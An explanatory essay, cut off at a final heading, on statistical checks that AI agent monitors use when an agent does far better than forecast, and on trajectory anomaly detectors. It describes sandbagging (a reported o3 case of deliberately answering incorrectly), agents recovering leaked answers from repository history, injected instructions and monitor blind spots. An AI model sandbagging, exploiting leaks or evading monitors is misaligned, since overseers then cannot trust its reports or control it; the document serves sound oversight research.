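# What an AI monitor should infer when an agent does something its model called nearly impossible

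## When an agent does what its monitor thought nearly impossible

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It might edit code, run commands or search the web, then read the results and continue. Agents produce more activity than people can read, so the organisations that run them rely on monitors, which are automated systems that read the record of an agent's work and raise alarms. A monitor needs some expectation of what the agent can do and of the environment it works in. Sometimes the agent does something that was nearly impossible according to this expectation, and someone has to decide what to believe.

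Suppose a monitor gives an agent a 0.02 probability of solving each of 20 hard tasks, independently of the others, and the agent solves 6. By the monitor's figures, the most likely result was no solves at all, with a probability of about two thirds, and the probability of six or more was about two in a million. The score sheet may be wrong, the agent may have been lucky, the answers may have leaked, or the agent could be much better at these tasks than anyone knew. The overseer, meaning the people and systems jointly responsible for the agent, needs to distinguish these explanations because their remedies have little in common. Otherwise it might restrict an agent over a logging error, or patch a log while a far more capable agent than expected keeps its old permissions.

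### What the monitor has to go on

Most agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) treats each combination as an agent, and its data cover 497 agents built from 216 language models and 90 scaffolds. The same language model in a new scaffold is therefore a different agent, and a forecast for one may not hold for the other.

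A trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's actions, the results it saw and, where available, its written reasoning. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that the log also include everything the agent received at the start and everything the grader used to judge the result. They warn that it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent saw, because its instructions come from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), the scaffold and the company that provides the language model.

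The monitor's model is the set of probabilities, stated or learned, that the monitor assigns to the agent's possible actions and their results. The 0.02 in the example is a capability forecast, and *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a number can arise. The paper uses item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations. Each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and the probability of success is σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The result is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.02 when difficulty exceeds ability by 3.9. Ability is the sum of one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, which makes it possible to forecast success for pairings that nobody has tested.

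Such forecasts are useful, but a good track record does not show that the 0.02 is accurate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives the method of Ge and colleagues a score of 0.841 on software tasks not used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so halving every forecast would not change it. A forecaster can therefore be good at telling hard tasks from easy ones and still give 0.02 when the right figure is 0.1. There is also little direct evidence for any single small forecast. The data in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* average 1.2 trials per pairing of agent and task, with each trial treated as an independent draw, as in the example. One or two attempts cannot establish a success rate of 2 per cent, so the figure is extrapolated from other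 agents and tasks.

Other monitors work from a learned picture of normal behaviour. TraceAegis, one of several detectors that *AgentSpy* (2026) reviews, builds a profile of how an agent usually calls its tools and looks for departures from it. Some of a monitor's expectations are only a list of assumptions about the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes typical ones: nothing is left over from earlier tasks, the agent cannot reach the correct answers, and the set-up has not changed since release. These assumptions have no numbers attached, but a monitor that relies on them is in practice giving a probability close to zero to whatever they exclude.

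### Four explanations

The record may be false. The score sheet may show 6 when the agent solved one task or none. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) rechecks scores that benchmarks have already recorded. The failures it looks for include passes that the benchmark's own grader does not reproduce and tasks that an agent reports as finished when the state of the environment contradicts it. Trajectories can also have gaps. A helper script that the agent starts may do things that the trajectory does not record, by accident or by intent, so *AgentSpy* monitors from outside the agent's own process.

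Or the monitor's model may be right, and something rare happened by chance. An overseer who watches enough batches of tasks will eventually see a two-in-a-million batch, though few watch that many.

An environment fault is an error in the task, the scorer or the surroundings. Zhu and colleagues require that an agent can solve a test's task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Either condition can fail. In one customer-service benchmark, they found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38 per cent of the tasks. In another benchmark, *Hodoscope* (2026) traced the inflated scores of five models to correct code that agents could recover from the project's own history. Not all of this is cheating. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that ordinary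 searching or file access can invalidate a measurement without breaking any rule, and that a broken scorer can produce a misleading score without any strategic behaviour by the agent.

The remaining explanation is unmeasured capability, meaning the agent can do something that earlier tests did not reveal. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration unless it says how the testers elicited the ability. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which the configuration made models look less capable than they were. Adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10 per cent, and a scoring bug in one benchmark led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. A forecast fitted to results like these will be too low even if nobody has hidden anything.

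Some unmeasured capability, though, is concealed, meaning that the agent deliberately did not show it when tested. Hiding capability this way is usually called sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. In one of the cases Kirgis and colleagues list, OpenAI's model o3 reasons in writing that it expects a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and decides to "intentionally answer incorrectly".

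The six solves cannot show which kind of unmeasured capability is present. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes elicitation from detection. Elicitation means recovering an agent's full ability, whatever was limiting it, while detection means determining whether the agent was sandbagging, without accusing innocent models. If the agent really did solve six tasks by the intended route, the overseer has learned that the ability exists, but needs evidence from the earlier tests to learn why they missed it.

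### Where the error sits

The environment fault and the unmeasured capability are both cases of model misspecification, even though the first means the agent is less capable than its score suggests and the second means it is more capable than its reputation suggests. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The monitor's model fixes the success rate at 0.02 and has no parameters to adjust, so it is misspecified if the true rate is anything else, whatever the cause.

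In the formula of Ge and colleagues, the error could be in the estimate of the agent's ability, θ, or of the tasks' difficulty, β. Six solves in 20 is a rate of 0.3, which corresponds to a gap between ability and difficulty of about −0.8 instead of −3.9. The overseer can account for the difference by raising θ by about 3, which would mean the agent is better than anyone thought, or by lowering β by about 3, which would mean the tasks, as actually set, were easier than anyone thought, for instance because the agent had access to the answers. Both changes give the same probability of success, so the number of passes cannot show which is right, and more attempts by the same agent on the same tasks would not help.

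A third possible error is the assumption that the agent solves each task independently. Suppose six of the tasks come from one code repository and its history contains all six answers. An agent that finds the history solves all six at once. The monitor's figure of two in a million comes from multiplying six probabilities as if each success were separate, when the agent made only one discovery.

A false record could also be called misspecification, since the monitor's model doesn't describe how events become records. Jewson declines to say whether the data or the model is at fault in such cases, and notes that an outlier may be bad data or a sign of something the model left out. Treating false records separately is still useful in practice, because an overseer can often check a record without any theory about the agent.

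Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose that one of the six solves was a scoring error, three came from leaked answers and two were genuine. Excluding the leaked tasks and counting the scoring error as a failure leaves 2 solves in 17 tasks. If the monitor's original estimates were right, a result at least that good would occur 4–5% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation for the two remaining solves, though it seemed very unlikely to explain all six. A single task can also involve both a fault and a capability. An agent that finds an answer in a project's history has exploited a fault, but finding it may take a skill that no one had measured, and for some purposes that skill may be more worrying than the one the task was meant to test.

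### Why updating inside the model cannot settle it

There is a standard recipe for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, and it is natural to reach for it here. A probability model says how probable each possible set of data y is, usually depending on some unknown quantity θ (from here on, any unknown, not only an agent's ability). The probability of the observed data for a given θ, written p(y | θ), is the likelihood. The prior, p(θ), is the probability given to each value of θ before the data arrive, and the posterior, p(θ | y), is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

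p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the likelihood averaged over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

A less certain monitor would consider three possible success rates, instead of assuming 0.02, and update on the six solves.

| Success rate per task | Prior | Probability of exactly 6 solves in 20 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
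| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00000003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0000019 | 0.0125 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.987 |

The monitor is now almost 99 per cent sure that the rate is 0.05. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is poor, because even at that rate six or more solves would happen only about once in 3,000 batches. The posterior probabilities of the listed rates must add up to 1, so Bayes' rule gives most of the probability to the least bad rate, even though every rate on the list fits the result poorly.

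*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) makes this point more generally. A reasoner that learns only by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed set of possibilities can never come to believe anything outside that set, so the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". Theorems that guarantee convergence on the truth assume that the truth was in the set to begin with.

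Collecting more data does not help either. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that when a finite list of values omits the true one, the posterior under standard conditions concentrates on the listed value closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If the agent's real rate were 0.3 and it attempted thousands of similar tasks, the monitor would become ever more certain of 0.05, the closest value on its list. More data usually corrects for a bad prior, but Jewson notes that it generally does not correct for a misspecified likelihood.

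We can extend the list of possible rates to every value from 0 to 1. If all values are equally plausible at first, the posterior average after six solves is about 0.32, and the model fits the count. But a gifted agent and a mediocre one with access to the answers could both have that rate, and this model can't distinguish them. Someone has to add the leak, the false record and the hidden ability to the model as separate possibilities, each with its own consequences for the data. This is a sensible change, but applying Bayes' rule does not add those possibilities by itself.

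No list will be complete. Laskey (1991), in *Conflict and Surprise*, describes every model as a "small world" resting on background assumptions that it does not represent, and gives the example of a diagnostic system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease is missing from its model. One might add a final entry for "something not on the list", but applying Bayes' rule would then require the probability of six solves if something unlisted were going on. Laskey observes that getting this number properly means building the alternative model first, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to save. Gelman and Shalizi add that the extra entry would generally change the posterior substantially, so a careless guess at its likelihood could distort the result.

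### Two meanings of "statistical model checking"

Gelman and Shalizi recommend stepping outside the model and checking it. This is called model checking, but "statistical model checking" is also an established term in computer science for a different activity, which Legay and Delahaye survey in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010). Practitioners in that field simulate a partly random system a finite number of times and use a hypothesis test to judge whether it meets a specification. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies this method to a simulated population in which a language model controls one member. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a monitoring tool named AgentGuard uses a related technique. It learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs, and checks properties against that model.

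This sort of verification assumes the model is correct and works out what follows from it. If AgentGuard has learned a wrong model of the agent, its checks are based on that mistake. The overseer needs to check the model in the statistician's sense, by simulating data from the fitted model and seeing whether they resemble what happened. This doesn't require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi compare the situation to physics around 1900, when physicists could see that something in Newtonian physics had to change before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

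In the example, the check takes a few lines of code that simulate 20 tasks at a success rate of 0.02 and repeat this a million times. About two of the simulated batches will contain six or more solves. Gelman and Shalizi stress, however, that the aim is to learn how a model fails, since we already know it is not exactly true, and that a good check is sensitive to a particular error. Counting solves shows that the model fits badly, and checking how often the simulated solves all fall in the same code repository, as the real ones might, would point towards one cause.

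## Measuring how surprising an outcome is

### Improbable compared with what

A fair coin flipped 100 times can produce about 10^30 different sequences of heads and tails, all equally likely. Whichever sequence comes up had a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so that low probability is no reason to doubt the coin. Agent trajectories are similar. If an agent makes 1,000 choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the monitor's model, every possible trajectory has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. A monitor that raised an alarm at every improbable trajectory would therefore raise one on every run.

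Laskey therefore argues that an observation is improbable only relative to the others that might have occurred. She describes a rule that J. D. F. Habbema proposed in 1976, in work on medical diagnosis. The rule defines a set of surprising outcomes. Every outcome in the set must be less probable than every outcome outside it, and the total probability of the set must be below some threshold α. In the 20-task example, each additional solve makes the outcome less probable, so with α at 1 per cent the set consists of three or more solves, which have a total probability of 0.7 per cent. Six solves would still be in the set if α were 1 in 100,000.

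The rule gives the right answer for an ordinary sequence of coin flips, since no sequence is less probable than any other and the surprising set is empty. But the set is also empty if the coin lands heads 100 times in a row, which would make most people suspect the coin. That result counts as surprising under the rule only if the outcome is defined as the number of heads, because one sequence gives 100 heads and about 10^29 sequences give 50. How the outcome is described also matters for the agent. Its probability of solving the particular six tasks it solved and no others was about 5 in 100 billion, while its probability of solving exactly six tasks, whichever they were, was about 1.9 in a million.

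Some statisticians would object to this comparison because it violates the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept. Under that principle, only the data that occurred should affect one's conclusions, so the probability of seven solves should be irrelevant when the agent solved six. Laskey replies that the principle applies to a reasoner's true model. The monitor's model is an approximation, and the probabilities it gives to unobserved outcomes can help show whether it is still good enough to use.

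### Running a predictive check

A predictive check makes the comparison routine. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, list its ingredients: a distribution from which to simulate data, a function that reduces a dataset to a single number, and a real dataset to check. The function is the test statistic, T. The check then has four steps:

1. Choose T before seeing the outcome, so that large values indicate a poor fit.
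2. Simulate many datasets from the model and calculate T for each.
3. Calculate T for the real data.
4. Find the share of simulated datasets whose T is at least as large as the real one.

This share estimates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is right.

In the example T is the number of solves, and the model is simple enough to give the p-value exactly:

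P(T ≥ 6) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20−k), summed over k from 6 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 20. For k = 6 there are 38,760 ways, each with a probability of 4.8 in 100 billion, for a total probability of 1.87 in a million. Seven or more solves add 0.08 in a million, so the p-value is about 1.95 in a million.

Most models of agents have no such formula, and estimating tiny probabilities by simulation takes many runs. A million simulated batches would have a 14 per cent chance of containing none with six or more solves. Estimating the p-value to within about 10 per cent would take around 50 million batches. With too few runs, even moderate p-values can be noticeably off. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, recalculated a textbook p-value of 0.26 that came from 200 simulations, and got 0.208 with a million.

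If the model is right, p-values of 0.05 or less should occur in 5 per cent of checks, 0.01 or less in 1 per cent, and so on. Statisticians call p-values with this property uniform, or calibrated. P-values computed from counts can only approximate it. In the example, the largest possible p-values are 1, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.007, with nothing in between. An overseer who investigated every p-value below 0.05 would therefore investigate only batches with three or more solves, and would have false alarms in 0.7 per cent of batches instead of 5 per cent.

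### Choosing the test statistic

A check can only find errors that affect its test statistic. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, simulate 100 trials in which each result copies the previous one with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a fresh coin flip. They then fit a model that assumes the trials are independent. The number of successes can't reveal this mistake, because a model with an adjustable success rate can match any number, but the number of switches between success and failure can, because copied results come in long runs. Similarly, counting the tasks an agent solves can't reveal that the results are linked by a shared leaked answer.

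There are infinitely many possible statistics, and analysts may be tempted to choose one after looking at the data. Covington and Miller suspect this happened in a standard teaching example, Simon Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements from 1882. Two of the measurements are far too low, and the textbook check uses the smallest measurement as its statistic. The check finds a problem, but someone who had not seen the data would have had no reason to choose the smallest measurement over the largest.

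Choosing what to measure after seeing a batch is a problem because every batch is unusual in some respect. If an overseer checks 50 unrelated features of a batch, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking odd when nothing is wrong, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one will look odd. Reporting only that feature, with a p-value of 0.01, would be misleading.

An overseer can still use several statistics if they are all chosen beforehand and their combined false-alarm rate is limited. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides that limit by the number of tests, so with ten tests and an overall limit of 1 per cent, each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.001. Covington and Miller also describe alpha spending, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate in advance between successive rounds of criticising and improving a model. In one example they allow two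 rounds and an overall rate of 20 per cent, with 10 per cent for each round.

### Prior and posterior predictive checks

In the example, the monitor's model has a fixed success rate, so the simulation can use that rate. If the rate is uncertain, the simulation must draw rates from a distribution, and there are two obvious choices.

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, separates a model into a part for criticism and a part for estimation. In symbols:

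p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

The joint density of θ and y is the product of the posterior, p(θ | y), which is used to estimate θ, and p(y), which is used to criticise the model. Bayes' rule divides by p(y), so the posterior leaves out what p(y) shows about the fit. A prior predictive check uses that information by repeatedly drawing θ from the prior and simulating data with it.

The monitor in the previous section considered three success rates. A quarter of its simulated batches use a rate of 0.01, half use 0.02 and a quarter use 0.05. About 8 in 100,000 of these batches contain six or more solves. Updating made the monitor 99 per cent sure of the 0.05 rate, but the prior predictive check gives it good reason to doubt all three.

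But the check is only as informative as the prior. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely and the p-value for six solves is 0.71. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, point out that the effort of specifying an informative prior is wasted if the model is unsuitable. They add that a failed check with such a prior cannot distinguish a bad prior from a bad model.

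The posterior predictive check, which Rubin (1984) developed in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, draws θ from the posterior instead. It works with vague priors and needs little computation beyond fitting the model. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) describes it as probably the most widely used method. But it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it.

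The effect can be drastic. Suppose the monitor starts with all rates equally plausible and updates on the six solves. Its expected rate is then around 0.32, and about 60 per cent of its simulated batches contain six or more solves, giving a p-value of about 0.6. This is not evidence that the model is good, because any count from 1 to 20 would have given a p-value between 0.5 and 0.75. The monitor would have fitted the model to that count before checking it.

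Hjort and colleagues prove a similar result for measurements that follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. As the prior becomes vaguer or the data more plentiful, the posterior predictive p-value approaches one half whatever the data are. They conclude that a value of 0.28 may be extremely surprising in one problem while 0.06 is unremarkable in another. Better computation would not fix this, since *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) gets uncalibrated results with draws from the posterior even in an example where every calculation is exact. Draws from the prior give calibrated results in the same example.

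Gelman and Shalizi are less concerned about this, because they treat the posterior predictive p-value as an ordinary probability within the model, with no special problem of interpretation. They also generally prefer graphs to p-values. Bayarri and Castellanos argue that a small posterior predictive p-value can safely be read as a sign of misfit, but that a value such as 0.4 does not establish that the model fits. This is a problem for a monitor, which has to notice when its model fails but may get a value like 0.4 even then.

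### Repairing the double use of data

Hjort and colleagues correct the posterior predictive p-value by treating it as a test statistic. They simulate new datasets from the prior and the model, calculate each one's posterior predictive p-value, and use the share at least as low as the real one as a calibrated p-value. For the monitor with three possible rates, the posterior predictive p-value of six solves is about 1 in 3,100 and the calibrated one is about 1 in 12,000, the same as in the prior predictive check. The method takes a lot of computation because each simulated dataset needs its own set of simulations, so 1,000 datasets with 1,000 simulations each require a million in total. The result also depends on the prior again, which Hjort and colleagues consider correct because the prior is part of what they are testing.

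Splitting the data is simpler. Li and Huggins fit the model to one part and check it against the rest. Suppose the agent solved none of the first ten tasks and six of the last ten, and the statistic is the number solved in the last ten. A monitor that began with all solve rates equally plausible and updated on all twenty tasks would get a posterior predictive p-value of 0.10. If it updated only on the first ten, the p-value would be 0.004. The split check reveals the change halfway through, which the full-batch check largely hides because it uses the last ten tasks both to fit the model and to test it.

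Split checks also have weaknesses. Their p-values are only guaranteed to be uniform for large datasets, and fitting the model to only part of the data wastes information. They can also miss errors, and Li and Huggins give the example of a model that overstates how much individual measurements vary. If the statistic is the average, their basic check has almost no chance of detecting this, however much data there is. They propose a "divided" version whose chance of detecting an error approaches 1 as the data grow, although the basic version does better with small datasets or large errors.

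Another option is to leave out one observation at a time, fit the model to the others, and see where the missing observation falls in the resulting forecast. This wastes very little data. But Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that the results are not independent, because each observation helps to produce the forecasts for all the others. Standard tests assume independence and therefore reject models less often than they should, so the paper provides tests that allow for the dependence. It also notes that checking each observation against a forecast made only from earlier ones avoids the double use of the data, which suits a monitor that watches an agent as it runs.

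Covington and Miller's uniform parametrization checks use all the data and remain calibrated. The checks rewrite everything random in a model, including its unknown parameters, in terms of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, called u-values. In the 20-task example, each task has a u-value, and the agent solves the task if that value is at least 0.98. Once the results are known, the check assigns each solved task a random u-value between 0.98 and 1 and each unsolved task a random u-value below 0.98. If the monitor's model were right, these 20 numbers would be evenly spread, but six of them, or 30 per cent, are in the top 2 per cent of the range.

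When a model has unknown parameters, the method draws them from the posterior and computes u-values for each draw. Covington and Miller prove that if the model is right, the u-values from a single draw are exactly uniform and independent for datasets of any size. Different draws are not independent because they all come from the same data, so the method tests each draw separately and combines the p-values with a formula designed for dependent tests.

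The same few tests work for any model, which reduces the need to invent a statistic for each problem. In the example with copied results, a test of whether the u-values were evenly spread gave a p-value of 0.74, correctly indicating no problem with the overall success rate. A test for dependence between neighbouring trials gave a p-value of about 5 in a million. But the tests cannot always locate the fault, because a bad prior can make a sound part of the model look faulty. When Covington and Miller repeated the analysis with a prior that put the success rate at around 2 per cent, far too low for their data, the model failed every test, including the one for even spread that it had passed before.

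The choice of what to simulate from also matters for monitors that learn what normal behaviour looks like. Such a monitor might summarise each run by a few hidden variables and assume a simple distribution, called a prior, for them. Dutta and Moran studied a small model of this kind whose prior was a single bell curve, using data that formed two clusters. Data simulated from the prior failed a check against held-out data, but data simulated from hidden variables that the model had inferred from real examples passed. A failed check may therefore mean only that the prior was too simple, and the rest of the model may still be usable.

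### Comparing the model with a straw model

Habbema's rule requires ranking the possible outcomes by probability, which Laskey considers impractical for models with many linked variables. Laskey's own index of surprise needs only the probability of the outcome that occurred, under the current model and under a rival. The rival is a "straw model", a crude alternative that no one has to believe. Its job is to fit better than the current model in situations where the current model fails. If P(x) is the probability of outcome x under the monitor's model and S(x) its probability under the straw model, the index is:

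c = log₂( S(x) / P(x) )

The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means that the ratio has doubled.

A natural straw model for the example gives each count from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21. For six solves, the ratio is 0.0476 / 0.00000187, or about 25,000, and the index is 14.6 bits.

| Tasks solved | Probability under the monitor's model | p-value | Index of surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
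| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.060 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.00056 | 0.00060 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.000037 | 0.000039 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000019 | 14.6 |

High values are rare when the monitor's model is right. Laskey proves that the index then exceeds K with a probability below 2^−K, for any straw model. The proof is short. Consider all the outcomes whose index is above K. For each of them, S(x) is more than 2^K times P(x). Adding these outcomes up gives:

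1 ≥ Σ S(x) > 2^K × Σ P(x)

The sum on the left is at most 1 because the straw model's probabilities add up to 1 over all outcomes. The sum on the right is the probability, under the monitor's model, that the index exceeds K. Dividing by 2^K gives the result. If no outcome has an index above K, the probability is zero and the result holds trivially.

If the monitor's model is right, the probability of an index of 14.6 or more is therefore at most about 1 in 25,000. The p-value, which is the actual probability, is about 20 times smaller, so the bound is loose here. But the bound needs no simulation and holds even if the straw model is poorly chosen.

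A poorly chosen straw model may miss real alarms, though it will not raise false ones. If the straw model had a fixed success rate of 0.001 per task, six solves would be even less probable under it than under the monitor's model, and the index would be about −26 bits. With a rate of 0.3, the index would be 16.6 bits. Making all counts equally likely gives an index two bits lower than that lucky guess, but it works reasonably well whatever the agent's real rate is.

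For models with many variables, Laskey discusses a comparison with a straw model that treats the variables as unrelated. Jensen and colleagues proposed this comparison in 1990 as an index of conflict for diagnostic systems, and the index is positive when the straw model predicts the observations better. A disease tends to produce certain symptoms together, so a good diagnostic model should usually predict a patient's combination of symptoms better than the straw model does. If the straw model does much better, the combination does not resemble any disease on the system's list. Similarly, a monitor might expect agents that solve hard tasks to solve easy ones too. An agent that solved six hard tasks and failed most of the easy ones would score highly on the index, even if neither total were remarkable. Small positive values mean little, though, and Laskey constructs a case in which the index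 is positive 55 per cent of the time although the model is right.

The straw model can also include knowledge of how a model might fail. Laskey suggests attaching "rebuttals" to each part of a model, which are conditions under which that part does not apply. For the monitor, one rebuttal might be that the agent can read the project's history. Fully modeling what happens under each rebuttal would be laborious, so the straw model assumes only that the usual relationship no longer holds.

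The straw model has to be fixed before the outcome is known. Otherwise the overseer could choose one that assigns probability 1 to whatever happened, which Laskey calls the "20-20 hindsight" model. Six solves would then score 19 bits, and any sequence of 100 fair coin flips would score 100 bits. The proof fails at its first step because each outcome now has its own straw model. In the example, the probabilities these models assign to their own outcomes add up to 21, one for each possible count, but the proof requires a total of at most 1.

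### What a small p-value supports

A p-value of two in a million is strong evidence against the monitor's model as a whole. The model's assumptions are that the success rate is 0.02, the tasks are independent, the scorer works and the record is accurate. An error in any one of these could have produced the six solves.

Two in a million is the probability of a result this extreme if the model is right. It is not the probability that, given the result, the model is right and the agent was merely lucky. That probability also depends on how plausible the other explanations were beforehand and how well they account for six solves.

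The model may already include the right explanation as a rare possibility. Suppose the monitor's model had included a 1 in 100,000 chance that the answers had leaked. Six solves caused by a leak would then be improbable under the model, but the model would not be wrong. In such cases, Laskey suggests looking for independent evidence of the rare event, like a log entry that shows the agent opening the answer file. If the model predicts that evidence when there is a leak, finding it will typically reduce the index of surprise.

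The overseer should also look at the estimated success rate, because a small p-value doesn't show how large the model's error is. Gelman and Shalizi observe that with enough data one can detect some departure from any model. If an agent's true success rate were 0.025 instead of the expected 0.02, it would solve about 2,500 of 100,000 independent tasks instead of 2,000, and the p-value would be far smaller than the two in a million for six solves in 20. Few overseers would change an agent's permissions over such a small difference in rate. Six solves in 20 has a larger p-value but suggests a rate 15 times higher than expected.

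A large p-value is reassuring only if the check would probably have given a small one had something been wrong. For example, an agent that could solve all 20 tasks but deliberately solved none would get a p-value of 1.

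## Raising alarms while agents run

Counting solves works once a batch is finished. A monitor that watches an agent at work may have to judge the run after every step, before there are any solves to count, and it has no list of probabilities for the possible tool calls. Most such monitors therefore have to learn what is normal from examples.

### Three detectors of unusual trajectories

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds its detector from the order and content of an agent's tool calls, which are often available even when the agent's prompts and reasoning are confidential. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments by looking up symptom keywords, requesting a recommendation and fetching a checklist from each recommended department. TraceAegis infers from normal runs which tools follow which, and which can come in either order. It then splits each run into short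 units, so a run for a patient who needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules.

A new run has to pass two checks. The structural check tests whether each unit of the run has appeared before. If they all have, a language model does a semantic check of whether the conditions in the matching rules hold. A run that calls the tools in a new order fails the structural check. One that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes it, because the sequence of calls is familiar, but fails the semantic check.

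The main test used this agent and another that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. The researchers created the abnormal runs by giving the agents improper tasks, planting malicious instructions in tool responses, or breaking the link between symptoms and departments. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital runs and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing runs. DeepSeek-V3 alone caught about 77 per cent. The published precision and accuracy figures imply that TraceAegis raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal hospital runs and 7 per cent of normal purchasing runs.

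Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers injected the anomalies. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks that the report should have described. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

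*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) replaces explicit rules with a recurrent autoencoder. This small neural network represents each step as a list of numbers, reads the steps in order, compresses the whole run into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the original sequence from them. Because it is trained only on good runs, it should rebuild familiar sequences well and malformed ones badly. A second part of the model also turns the task description into 128 numbers. Training moves these numbers closer to those for the task's own run and further from those for other tasks' runs, so a sensible plan for the wrong task should also stand out. The model was scored on F1, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and where 1 is perfect. Training on both reconstruction and task fit gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for task fit alone and 0.75 for reconstruction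 alone.

Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 normal trajectories from two public datasets. For the main test, GPT-5 made 836 anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good trajectories. For example, it added a check for scheduled tower maintenance to a trajectory for a customer's request about roaming charges and a new phone. Trajectory Guard caught 91 per cent of these anomalies, and 94 per cent of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 5 per cent of the 1,000 normal runs in the test. It took about 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while the language models tested as judges took over 550, but the best judge was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95.

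Two further test sets did not rely on GPT-5 to define an anomaly. Trajectory Guard caught 86 per cent of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark with simulated and real tools, and 92 per cent of 184 failure logs from systems of cooperating agents. Neither set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Trajectory Guard's F1 score also fell with length, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. This is a serious limitation because many agents take hundreds of steps.

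TrajAD (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns from faulty runs as well as good ones, and reports the step where the first fault occurs. An overseer could then return the agent to the step before the fault instead of restarting the task. To get enough examples, the researchers spoiled one step in a good run and had a language model continue from there. The spoiled step might contain bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, start a pointless detour, or leave the agent working on a task that was already finished or had become impossible. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original for a total of 63,484. All the faults are synthetic, though human reviewers of a 500-run sample agreed with the recorded position of the fault 94.5 per cent of the time.

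The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on these pairs. On held-out trajectories its F1 was 0.82, up from 0.70 before fine-tuning. It found the faulty step in 54 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if it described the fault as well as giving the step number, because models often guessed the number without identifying the problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues then left one field, the control of simulated physical agents, out of the training data. The detector still recognised faulty runs in that field almost as well as a version trained on it, but it located the fault in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for that version.

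These results show that detectors can recognise the kinds of disruption that researchers create on purpose, but they are weaker evidence that detectors would recognise an unexpected success. An agent that solved a very hard task by reading files, editing code and running tests in the usual order could look normal to TraceAegis, even if its success was nearly impossible according to the capability forecast. If the agent instead searched the project's history for the answer, the unfamiliar calls might raise an alarm.

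### Why a learned probability can mislead

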